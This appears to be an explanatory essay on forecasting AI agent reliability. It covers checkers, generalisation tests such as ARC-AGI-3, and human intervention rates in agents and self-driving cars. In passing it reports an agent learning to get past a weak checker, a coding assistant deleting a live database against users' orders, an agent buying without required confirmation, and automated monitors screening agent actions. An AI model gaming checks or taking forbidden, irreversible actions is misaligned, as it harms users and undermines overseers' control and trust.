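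Voting needs no checker, but the runs must produce answers that a program can compare, and the agent has to be right more often than wrong. On yes-or-no questions that it gets right 70% of the time, the majority of nine independent runs is right 90% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 27%. Voting also doesn't help when most runs make the same mistake, for example because a misleading invoice leads the model to the wrong answer every time.

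For most long work, then, the result depends on the checker. A passed check is evidence that the work is correct, and Bayes' rule shows how strong it is. Suppose that the checker passes 95% of correct work. The table gives the share of accepted results that are correct:

| Agent's success rate | Checker passes 5% of wrong work | Checker passes 1% of wrong work |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
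| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 5% | 50% | 83% |

Retrying until an answer passes the checker produces more accepted answers, but doesn't raise the share that are correct. That share depends on the agent's success rate and the checker. If the agent rarely solves a task, so many of the answers being checked are wrong that even occasional mistakes by the checker make up a large part of what it accepts. This happened with Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent. Fewer than a third of the answers to Erdős problems that its built-in checker accepted were correct.

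Some work has good checkers, such as the million test assertions behind the Bun port and Lean's check of a formal proof. Both take few resources to run and rarely pass incorrect work. But an agent may learn to get past a weaker checker, as METR (2026) saw with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR therefore has several people review suspicious runs, which an automatic system could not do.

Many jobs have no outside checker, so the agent may have to check its own work. The Princeton study measured whether agents were more confident about their successes than about their failures. Recent models were generally better at this than earlier ones on τ-bench. On GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended, there was no clear improvement, and some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. An agent that is equally confident about good and bad work cannot use its confidence to filter out mistakes, even if its average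 confidence matches its success rate.

Reliability also improves a great deal if errors are separable, meaning that a checker can find each one where it occurs and the agent can redo that part alone. Without checks, a job of 50 stages, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds about once in 200 attempts. If a perfect check follows each stage and the agent may try each stage up to three times, the job succeeds 95% of the time. If someone can only check the finished product, the agent has to start over after every failure. It would run about 9,700 stages on average to get one good result, compared with 56 if it could repeat each stage until it passed.

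When an AI agent prepares company accounts, a program can catch some errors early by checking that the totals balance and that each payment matches a bank record. The program cannot easily tell whether the agent has treated a van as equipment when the owner uses it privately, and that mistake can run through several pages of accounts that still balance.

Some errors can't be fixed by trying again. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database after users had forbidden it to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the required confirmation. A check helps in such cases only if it happens before the action, so the system has to wait for approval before acting.

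### Matching the evidence to the forecast

Pass@k is the right measure for forecasting whether an agent can do a task at least once, and poor consistency is no reason to lower that forecast.

A forecast of dependable work on the first attempt needs a count of successes on fresh tasks, and a short record without failures is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an agent gets 98% of company accounts right, and otherwise expects it to get 95% right. (These figures are again invented.)

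| Result | Likelihood ratio | The 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 49 of 50 correct | 1.8 | 31% |
| 50 of 50 correct | 4.7 | 54% |
| 150 of 150 correct | 106 | 96% |

A failure rate of one in 50 makes a large difference, and it takes about 150 successes in a row to be fairly confident that an agent's rate is lower than that. Running the same company's accounts 150 times would show whether the agent is consistent, but it might only be good at that company's accounts, so measuring how widely it succeeds requires testing it on new companies.

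The same counting works for an agent with retries and checks, as long as the tester tests the whole system and counts both the wrong results it accepts and the jobs it gives up on. High pass@k from the agent alone should raise this forecast only if a good checker already exists for the work. With such a checker, even an agent that fails half its runs could support a confident forecast.

For forecasts several years ahead, the growth of the 80% horizon is more useful than one model's consistency score, because it shows whether reliability is improving along with ability. Whether companies will let agents act unattended also depends on how bad the failures are. Two agents could each succeed 99% of the time, but no company would treat them as equal if one occasionally left a report unfinished and the other occasionally deleted the records it was working from.

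## Testing whether the ability carries over to unfamiliar domains

An agent that has prepared 150 companies' accounts correctly might still fail at its first payroll. That failure would matter for a forecast that agents can do most office work, but not for a forecast that they can prepare small companies' accounts, which requires success only on new companies. The broader forecast requires success in unfamiliar domains, meaning kinds of task for which nobody specifically prepared the system or its harness.

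Unfamiliarity comes in degrees. The examples below are for an agent whose developer prepared it to do annual accounts.

| Degree | Example | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| New items of a known type | Accounts for companies it has never seen | It learned the task as well as the practice examples |
| A new task type in a known field | Finding out why a company keeps running short of cash | It can use its knowledge of bookkeeping for another purpose |
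| A new field | Planning the staff rota of a hospital ward | It can work out rules that nobody taught it |
| Work with no agreed scoring | Advising the owner on whether to buy a competitor | Experienced people find its judgement useful |

Work with no agreed scoring method can also occur in familiar fields. It is at the bottom of the table because developers struggle to train a system on work that nobody can score, so such work tends to stay unfamiliar to the system.

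### When preparation makes a task only look unfamiliar

New puzzles can still test a skill the model has already been trained on. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this can happen without leaked answers. A developer has a model generate and solve tasks that resemble a benchmark, uses a program to check the solutions, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of rounds, even a puzzle the testers kept secret may be very close to one in the model's training.

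ARC Prize believes that this happened with its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. Yet Gemini's reasoning referred to 3 as "green" and 6 as "magenta", which matches the benchmark's colour code. Its training data therefore almost certainly included a lot of ARC material, but this doesn't show how much that material raised its score.

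Preparation can also be hidden in a harness. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness's builders had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game, and a reader who saw only that score would have credited the strategy to the model.

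This kind of preparation is an artefact when the forecast is about unfamiliar work. With the invented numbers from the earlier example, a 30% chance that the developer trained the system on close imitations of the test tasks would cut the likelihood ratio of a high score from 10 to about 1.9.

Training an agent in a domain is not a problem when forecasting how well it will work in that same domain. For example, practice on 10,000 sets of accounts should make an agent more useful to a bookkeeper.

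### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to test the ability described in the "new field" row of the table. Each game, which ARC Prize calls an environment, appears on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

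The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, gravity and inside versus outside. To check that two games were different enough, the designers tested whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. They also rejected levels that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for the easy first level, which luck may sometimes solve. There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones, half of which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so practising on the public games should help less.

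ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level at first sight. A typical person may not be able to finish them all.

The score also depends on how many moves the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, then:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

ARC Prize caps the credit for beating the baseline. The baseline is roughly the median among people who finished the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15.

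This rule makes the percentages easy to misread. A score of 62.7% could come from a system that finishes every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that finishes about 63% of the games with the same number of actions as the baseline and finishes no levels in the rest. The rule also makes progress look more sudden. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a system that finished every level of every game just before the limit would score only 4%.

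### From 0.5% to 62.7%, and 99.9% on the same day

The best model at the March 2026 launch scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores on the private games then rose quickly.

| Date | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's standard | 0.50% |
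| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The last two rows differ in what the harness keeps from earlier moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations instead of losing the early parts.

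OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once OpenAI turned on the two memory features. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard set-up, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

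That seems the right outcome, because the two scores measure different things. The 62.7% score is the right one for a trend, since earlier models were tested under the same minimal conditions. Customers can use the memory features behind the 99.9% score, so it is the better guide to what they can do with Astra. The 99.9% score also differs from the Duke result, because keeping a model's reasoning is useful in almost any long task, whereas the Duke harness contained advice about particular games.

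Comparing a score achieved with OpenAI's features to one achieved without them exaggerates the progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Without the features, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is already remarkable for two months. How a system handles memory can evidently matter more than its reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% with the features and its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% without them at maximum effort.

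Astra also learned the games efficiently. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game, recording details such as the turn number and the player's position and inventory. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. Because the result contradicted that expectation, it is stronger evidence than an expected score would have been.

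Neither score shows how much practice OpenAI gave Astra on similar games. OpenAI was certainly paying attention to the benchmark by July, and the games are easy to imitate because a program can tell when a player has won. The private games are too different from the 25 public ones for memorisation to be enough, but a developer could build thousands of its own. The estimated probability that AI will be able to learn new rule-based games should therefore rise almost to certainty, while the probability that AI can learn a new job should rise much less. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says it is not claiming Astra is AGI and notes that real work is far more open-ended than games with fixed rules and goals.

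TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November and that ARC Prize confirmed the score. The article does not name the harness used. The gain over GPT-6 Astra would be 0.1 points with the Provider Adapter and 37 points with the Standard harness.

TecStudio also relays user complaints that the new model stops during long tasks to ask strange questions and repeats steps in loops. The model scored 53 on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor. Zvi, who tried the model for *AI #197*, thought it more intelligent but felt that it "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". The complaints and Zvi's view are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that a model can get a perfect score on unfamiliar games and still have trouble with everyday work.

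### Tests closer to ordinary work

Several benchmarks use tasks that resemble paid work, but the range of work they cover varies a lot. OpenAI's GDPval has 220 professional assignments, and the Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched benchmark tasks to a US government catalogue of occupations. GDPval covered 48% of work domains, the most of the 43 benchmarks studied. The nine Remote Labor Index projects in the collection covered 22%.

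OpenAI did not report a GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes noted in October 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it used GDPval v2, an internal successor with projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra. On a second test of professional work, Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison gives partial credit and covers 122 tasks for Astra but 113 for Fable.

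Both gains suggest that the progress extends beyond games and code. But outsiders cannot check an internal test, and a gain in points is hard to turn into a forecast. A client who wants a valuation cares how often the work is good enough to use, and a model could gain six points of partial credit without completing any more assignments.

Operating a computer through its screen is another useful test because so many jobs require it. In 2025, METR found that time horizons for this kind of work were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both grow at the same rate, computer use would trail software by 19 to 24 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and by three to four years at a doubling time of seven months. A forecaster could use this lag to turn a software trend into a rough date for office work, but only by assuming equal growth in both.

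More recent results for computer use are strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop computer tasks, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model also took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, down from 75 for the old one. These percentages cannot replace METR's comparison, because calculating a time horizon also requires knowing how long each task takes people. Still, anyone relying only on the 2025 gap is probably too pessimistic about computer use today.

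Research with no agreed answer is a harder test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up or remember the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, had a similar outcome.

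The contrast fits the table of degrees well, because the agents managed the programming, which was familiar, and fell short on the research judgement. But the study covered only two papers, and even if authors would accept 30% of such work in general, they would reject both papers 49% of the time. The judges also knew what they had done with the question themselves, which may have made them hard to please. Mixing the agents' papers with papers by other people, without telling the judges which was which, would help to show whether it did.

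AI advice may also fail to carry over to hands-on work. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Of the 77 who had help from mid-2025 models, 4 (5.2%) completed the whole set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet.

A difference of one person is not evidence that the AI made anyone worse. With so few successes, the true completion rate with AI help could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth of the rate without it to nearly three times that rate. The trial does count against the idea that those models would let most novices do the work, because then dozens of people would have finished. It is weak evidence about models released a year later. For forecasts about practical help, however, a small trial like this can be more informative than a large written test, since someone may know the right answer and still be unable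 to do the work.

### Does progress come from one general ability?

A success in one domain should change a forecast about another more if AI systems have a general ability that improves performance in every domain than if they have many separate skills, which improve where developers can train them. People have long disagreed about which view is right.

A good deal of data supports the first view. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is why Epoch AI can combine scores from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. On that index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Astra improved on its predecessors at mathematics, unfamiliar games and computer use in a single release. If each skill needed separate effort, we might expect the abilities of leading models to be much more uneven.

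Scores in different subjects can rise together even when skill in one doesn't help with another. Imagine a developer who releases five models and gives each one more practice than the last in both coding and law. If the scores in both subjects are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, they correlate perfectly, even if learning to code did nothing for legal work. To find out whether coding practice helps, the developer would have to train a sixth model with more coding practice but the same amount of legal practice as the fifth, and see whether its legal score went up. Outsiders rarely know enough about a model's training to make that comparison.

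Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI systems learn separate skills. They become good at what they get to practise, he says, and for most jobs the practice material does not exist. The internet holds a vast amount of code, but for most other work it holds only descriptions and advice. In his example, a model that has read strategy guides for the board game Dominion can write well about the game and still play it badly. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI, where an engineer may spend a week on a task to correct one observed weakness. He thinks developers would not need to buy improvements one at a time if progress came mostly from general ability.

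He thinks simulated practice does not solve the problem, because somebody still has to know what good work looks like. Even in coding, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. Products and political campaigns are even harder to judge, since the only real test is how millions of people react.

Wang and colleagues show that the available evidence is skewed towards work that is easy to check. Computing and mathematics account for 7.6% of US employment but dominate the benchmarks. They estimate that management is 88% digital, so agents could in principle attempt most of it, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples concern it. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3% of the examples. An AI model did the classification, and human annotators agreed with it about 90% of the time, which is accurate enough for gaps this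 large. An index built from these benchmarks can therefore rise quickly while providing very little evidence about AI's ability in management or law.

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 supports the first side, since it learned games that nobody had shown it, but doesn't settle the matter. Reed wrote in May, when no model had scored even 1%, that he had seen no compelling evidence of training that generalises broadly. The result is awkward for him, but his account is still compatible with it. The games give clear feedback within seconds, and developers can produce as many similar ones as they like, so they are close to ideal for practice. By contrast, someone deciding whether to buy a competing company may wait five years to learn whether the decision was good.

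The two views would disagree more sharply about a field with slow feedback and few records. If a model succeeded there, and its developer could show that the model had not been trained for the field, the success would be hard to explain without a general ability. This is close to the first item on Narayanan's list, that skills learned in games carry over to open-ended tasks, and no evidence that clear has appeared yet. For now, forecasters can reasonably give rising scores elsewhere a lot of weight when predicting progress in digital work with checkable results, where both views expect it. They should give the same scores much less weight for work like management, where a handful of direct tests would be better evidence than another 20 points on the index.

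### Why the number of domains matters more than the number of tasks

Suppose a tester picks eight domains at random from a long list, and an agent does well enough to pass in all eight. If the agent would pass in a share *p* of all the domains on the list, the chance of eight passes is *p*⁸. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 0.05^(1/8) = 0.69

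So an agent that passes in all eight domains could still fail in almost a third of unfamiliar domains. If it fails in one of the eight, the lower bound on its pass rate drops to 53%. Raising that bound to 90% requires 29 passes out of 29, and raising it to 95% requires 59 out of 59.

Giving the agent 800 more tasks in one of the eight domains does not tighten this bound. The extra tasks give a more precise measure of its ability in that domain, such as tax returns, but the uncertainty is about untested domains.

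The same thing happens with average scores. If success rates vary between domains with a standard deviation *s*, and a tester gives an agent *n* tasks in each of *m* domains, then:

standard error = √( *s*² / *m* + *w* / (*m* × *n*) )

Here *w* is the average chance variation of a single task within a domain. More tasks per domain shrink only the second part. For an agent with an average success rate of 70% and a standard deviation of 20 points between domains (invented figures), *w* is 0.17, and the results are:

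| Domains | Tasks in each | Total tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 20 points |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 8.4 points |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 7.2 points |
| 40 | 2 | 80 | 5.6 points |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 3.5 points |

Eighty tasks spread over 40 domains give a better estimate of general ability than 800 tasks in eight domains. A benchmark with thousands of programming tasks measures programming ability with very little error, but as an estimate of ability at work in general, it has the large error shown in the top row of the table.

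All of this assumes that testers choose domains at random, but in practice they choose domains they know how to score. The 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied cover only 56.5% of work domains. If a tester drew eight domains at random from that part and the agent passed in all of them, the 69% would apply only to that part. Someone who knew nothing about the rest could conclude only that the agent would pass in at least 39% of all domains (0.69 × 56.5%).

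A better test would draw occupations at random from the 743 that Wang and colleagues count as involving computer use. The tester would make the draw after the agent's release, so that nobody could prepare it for those occupations, and would pay people in each one to set a few tasks and judge the results. Twenty-nine occupations with three tasks each would make 87 tasks, fewer than many coding benchmarks have. A forecast about office work usually needs an estimate for jobs rather than job titles, which the tester could get by drawing occupations in proportion to the number of people who work in them.

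## Counting how often humans have to step in

An agent could pass in all 29 randomly drawn occupations while a person in each one answered its questions and undid its mistakes. That would be good evidence that agents can do the work with human help, but not that they can do it alone. A forecaster can distinguish the two using the intervention rate, which is how often a human corrects, redirects or rescues a system, per task or per unit of work.

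### Six kinds of human involvement

People help agents in several ways, and a count that lumps them together is hard to interpret.

| Kind of involvement | In the accounts example | What the agent must do to manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | The owner decides which accounts the company needs | Recognise what work is worth doing |
| Answering questions | The owner explains an unlabelled payment | Find the answer somewhere else |
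| Approving steps | A bookkeeper clicks "yes" before the agent emails a supplier | Know which actions are safe |
| Correcting course | The bookkeeper sees the agent recording a loan as income and stops it | Notice its own mistake |
| Rescuing a failed run | Someone restores a spreadsheet that the agent has corrupted | Recover from a failure |
| Checking the result | An auditor reviews the finished accounts | Produce work that people can use unread |

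Corrections and rescues are the most direct evidence about ability. The other kinds of help may continue however good the agent becomes. The law may require an auditor. A good human bookkeeper asks the owner about odd payments, and an agent that never asked would probably produce worse accounts. A forecast that an agent will work "without help" therefore has to specify which kinds of help it rules out. The accounts test described earlier allowed five written questions and no corrections.

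Choosing what to do may be the last part of the work that people hand over. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Counting only corrections to the code would miss most of what these users contributed.

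### Three ways to count

Suppose an agent attempts *n* tasks, people intervene *I* times in total, and a skilled person would need *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on up to *h*ₙ hours for the tasks. Two simple measures are:

interventions per task = *I* / *n*

interventions per hour of equivalent human work = *I* / (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ)

The second is better for comparing agents that do tasks of different lengths, since three interventions in a week's work are less of a burden than three in ten minutes' work. But both are averages, so they can hide how the help is distributed.

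Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose a measure without that problem. TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* interventions:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with *k* interventions or fewer) / *n*

Suppose two agents each complete 100 tasks with 100 interventions. The first needs no help on 90 tasks and ten interventions on each of the other ten, while the second needs one on every task. Both average one intervention per task, but TCR@0, the share of tasks completed without any intervention, is 90% for the first and 0% for the second. A firm could leave the first agent alone most of the time, but the second would always need someone nearby.

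TCR@k also keeps failed tasks in the denominator. Kolluri and colleagues use a second measure, which is the total number of interventions on only the tasks an agent completes. They had a good reason to leave out failures, because failing agents in their tests often repeated the same forbidden action until the run ended, and a real user would have given up. But an agent can lower that total by failing all its hard tasks, so the total should be reported with a success rate.

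The number of interventions also depends on how the software asks for approval. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks, which the agent cannot assume is trustworthy. If the software asks for approval of each action, the user steps in ten times. If it asks once whether the email is trustworthy, the user steps in once and the agent does the same ten tasks. On a benchmark of office and banking tasks, an agent designed to ask for approval less often in this way needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier secure agent. The test involved no human users. The researchers counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a user would have agreed, so the results do not measure corrections or rescues.

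### What driving shows about early intervention rates

People have counted interventions in driving for longer than in any other field. In 1995, a team led by Ernst Dickmanns of the Bundeswehr University Munich sent a Mercedes from Munich to Denmark and back, roughly 1,700 km. Computers controlled the steering, accelerator and brakes for about 95% of the distance. A human took over about once every 9 km on average, and the longest stretch without help was 158 km.

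That same year, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of 2,849 miles. They worked the accelerator and brakes themselves, so the minivan achieved its higher percentage on an easier task. Both journeys were mostly on motorways.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, though a reader in 1995 could easily have thought that driverless cars were 98% finished.

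The percentage made the remaining work look smaller than it was. American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for each road death, while Dickmanns's car needed help about every 5.6 miles, a gap of about 24 doublings. Most of the takeovers in 1995 would not have prevented a death, so the true gap was smaller, though still very large. The runs did suggest that cars could soon help to steer on motorways under a driver's supervision, and carmakers began selling lane-keeping systems in the early 2000s. But the runs had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about when cars could drive without anyone at the wheel, because they would have been about as likely whether driverless taxis were ten years away or 30.

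California later required companies testing cars with a safety driver to report disengagements every year. A disengagement was an occasion when the system failed or the driver had to take over for safety. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement, but the companies decided which takeovers counted and where to drive. A mile on an empty suburban road counted the same as a mile on a crowded city street.

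Waymo's miles per disengagement fell from about 30,000 in 2020 to about 8,000 in 2021, while the company was greatly expanding its testing in San Francisco. Harder streets are a much more likely explanation for the drop than the system becoming four times worse.

Its rival Cruise reported about 96,000 miles per disengagement in 2022, more than five times Waymo's figure for that year. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise staff were assisting its driverless cars remotely every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that this was how often cars requested help, that many requests resolved themselves before anyone looked, and that cars received assistance 2–4% of the time. Even on his account, cars requested advice about 20,000 or more times as often per mile as safety drivers took over, which is what the disengagement figure counts.

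The better disengagement figure did not predict which company would succeed. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in 2024. Waymo said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas.

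Waymo still uses human help, but of a different kind. When a car's software has low confidence about how to handle a blocked road, for example, it can send a question to a remote worker, and it stays in control of the car while it waits. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at a time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Waymo could remove the safety driver once the car could stay safe while waiting for an answer, even though it still needed answers.

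An office agent that cannot identify a payment can leave it until Monday with little harm, whereas a car at 60 miles an hour may have less than a second to react. This difference is a reason to expect many office agents to spend less time under constant supervision than cars did. Agents that can delete records or move money are more like cars, because a correction after the action may be too late.

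### Anthropic's measurements of its own agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gave some of the first large-scale figures on how people supervise agents. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

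A drop in interventions is stronger evidence of improved capability when the success rate also rises. If people had merely stopped paying attention, success on hard work should have fallen. But Anthropic employees were both the developers and the users, and Claude judged the difficulty and success of each session. The intervention figure is also an average across sessions, not a measure of the hardest tasks. Staff could also have learned to give clearer instructions, and Anthropic was improving the harness throughout, so the model may not account for all of the improvement.

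Data from customers show how different kinds of intervention can move in opposite directions. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users turned on automatic approval for the whole session about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions behind them did so more than 40% of the time. Yet the experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops.)

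So experience made people interrupt the agent more often but approve far fewer actions by hand. Suppose that a session has 20 turns of ten actions each. A new user who approves every action and interrupts in 5% of turns steps in 201 times, counting approvals. An experienced user who approves nothing by hand and interrupts in 9% of turns steps in about two times. If a report gave only the interruption rate, the agent would seem to have become worse.

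Users interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 19%, they had already received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Interruptions in this last group are not evidence of a weak agent. Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That may reflect good judgement about when to ask, although Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

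The study also found that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, though this may not be due to growing ability alone. Anthropic points out that the increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and suggests that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed. But the increase could also be smooth because customers moved gradually to each new model, so ability may have played a larger part than the lack of jumps suggests.

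The other result concerns companies that build their own agents on Claude. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have many more steps, so approving each step becomes impractical, and the users who attempt them may be more experienced. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that agents need less help with a compiler than with a one-line edit.

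### Research work at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company's next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and need less supervision. Of the six kinds of human involvement, the intern removes the need for some of the correcting, and the automated researcher would also have to remove the need for much of the choosing.

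The same announcement shows how much help the intern needs. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier worked this out from usage records, leaving out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

"At least one" intervention could mean a single clarifying sentence or an afternoon of repairs, and the average number of interventions could be anything above a half. The figure also covers only successes. OpenAI later put the success rate on tasks of this length at 35%. If that rate includes successes that people helped with, and if more than half of them still needed help, then agents completed fewer than 18% of such tasks alone, which is the relevant number for a forecast of unassisted research.

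Ramez Naam, whose estimates of real research horizons came up earlier, read OpenAI's chart as showing flat performance on real research tasks. OpenAI says success rates generally increased between January and July. Its later figures support that reading, at least for tasks of two to four hours, where the success rate has doubled since March. But a higher success rate doesn't show that researchers step in less often, since the additional successes may have needed just as much help.

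Another approach is the R&D Automation Index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the source of the claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while someone supervises. In August 2026, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

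These levels describe a style of working, not the number of interventions. A supervisor might correct an AL4 task once or 20 times. The rise from under 1% in February to 26% also depends on where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. If a lot of the work was just below that line in February, a modest reduction in the direction it needed would have moved a quarter of the work across. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

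Supervision is also becoming automated. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring program screened every action before it happened, more than a billion that month, and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second program flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of those cases. When a program takes over approvals, the number of human approvals can fall almost to zero even if the agents' ability hasn't changed.

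The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study behind the estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. People were still in control and AI mostly assisted them, but METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Readers cannot judge how strong those signs are, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies speed up.

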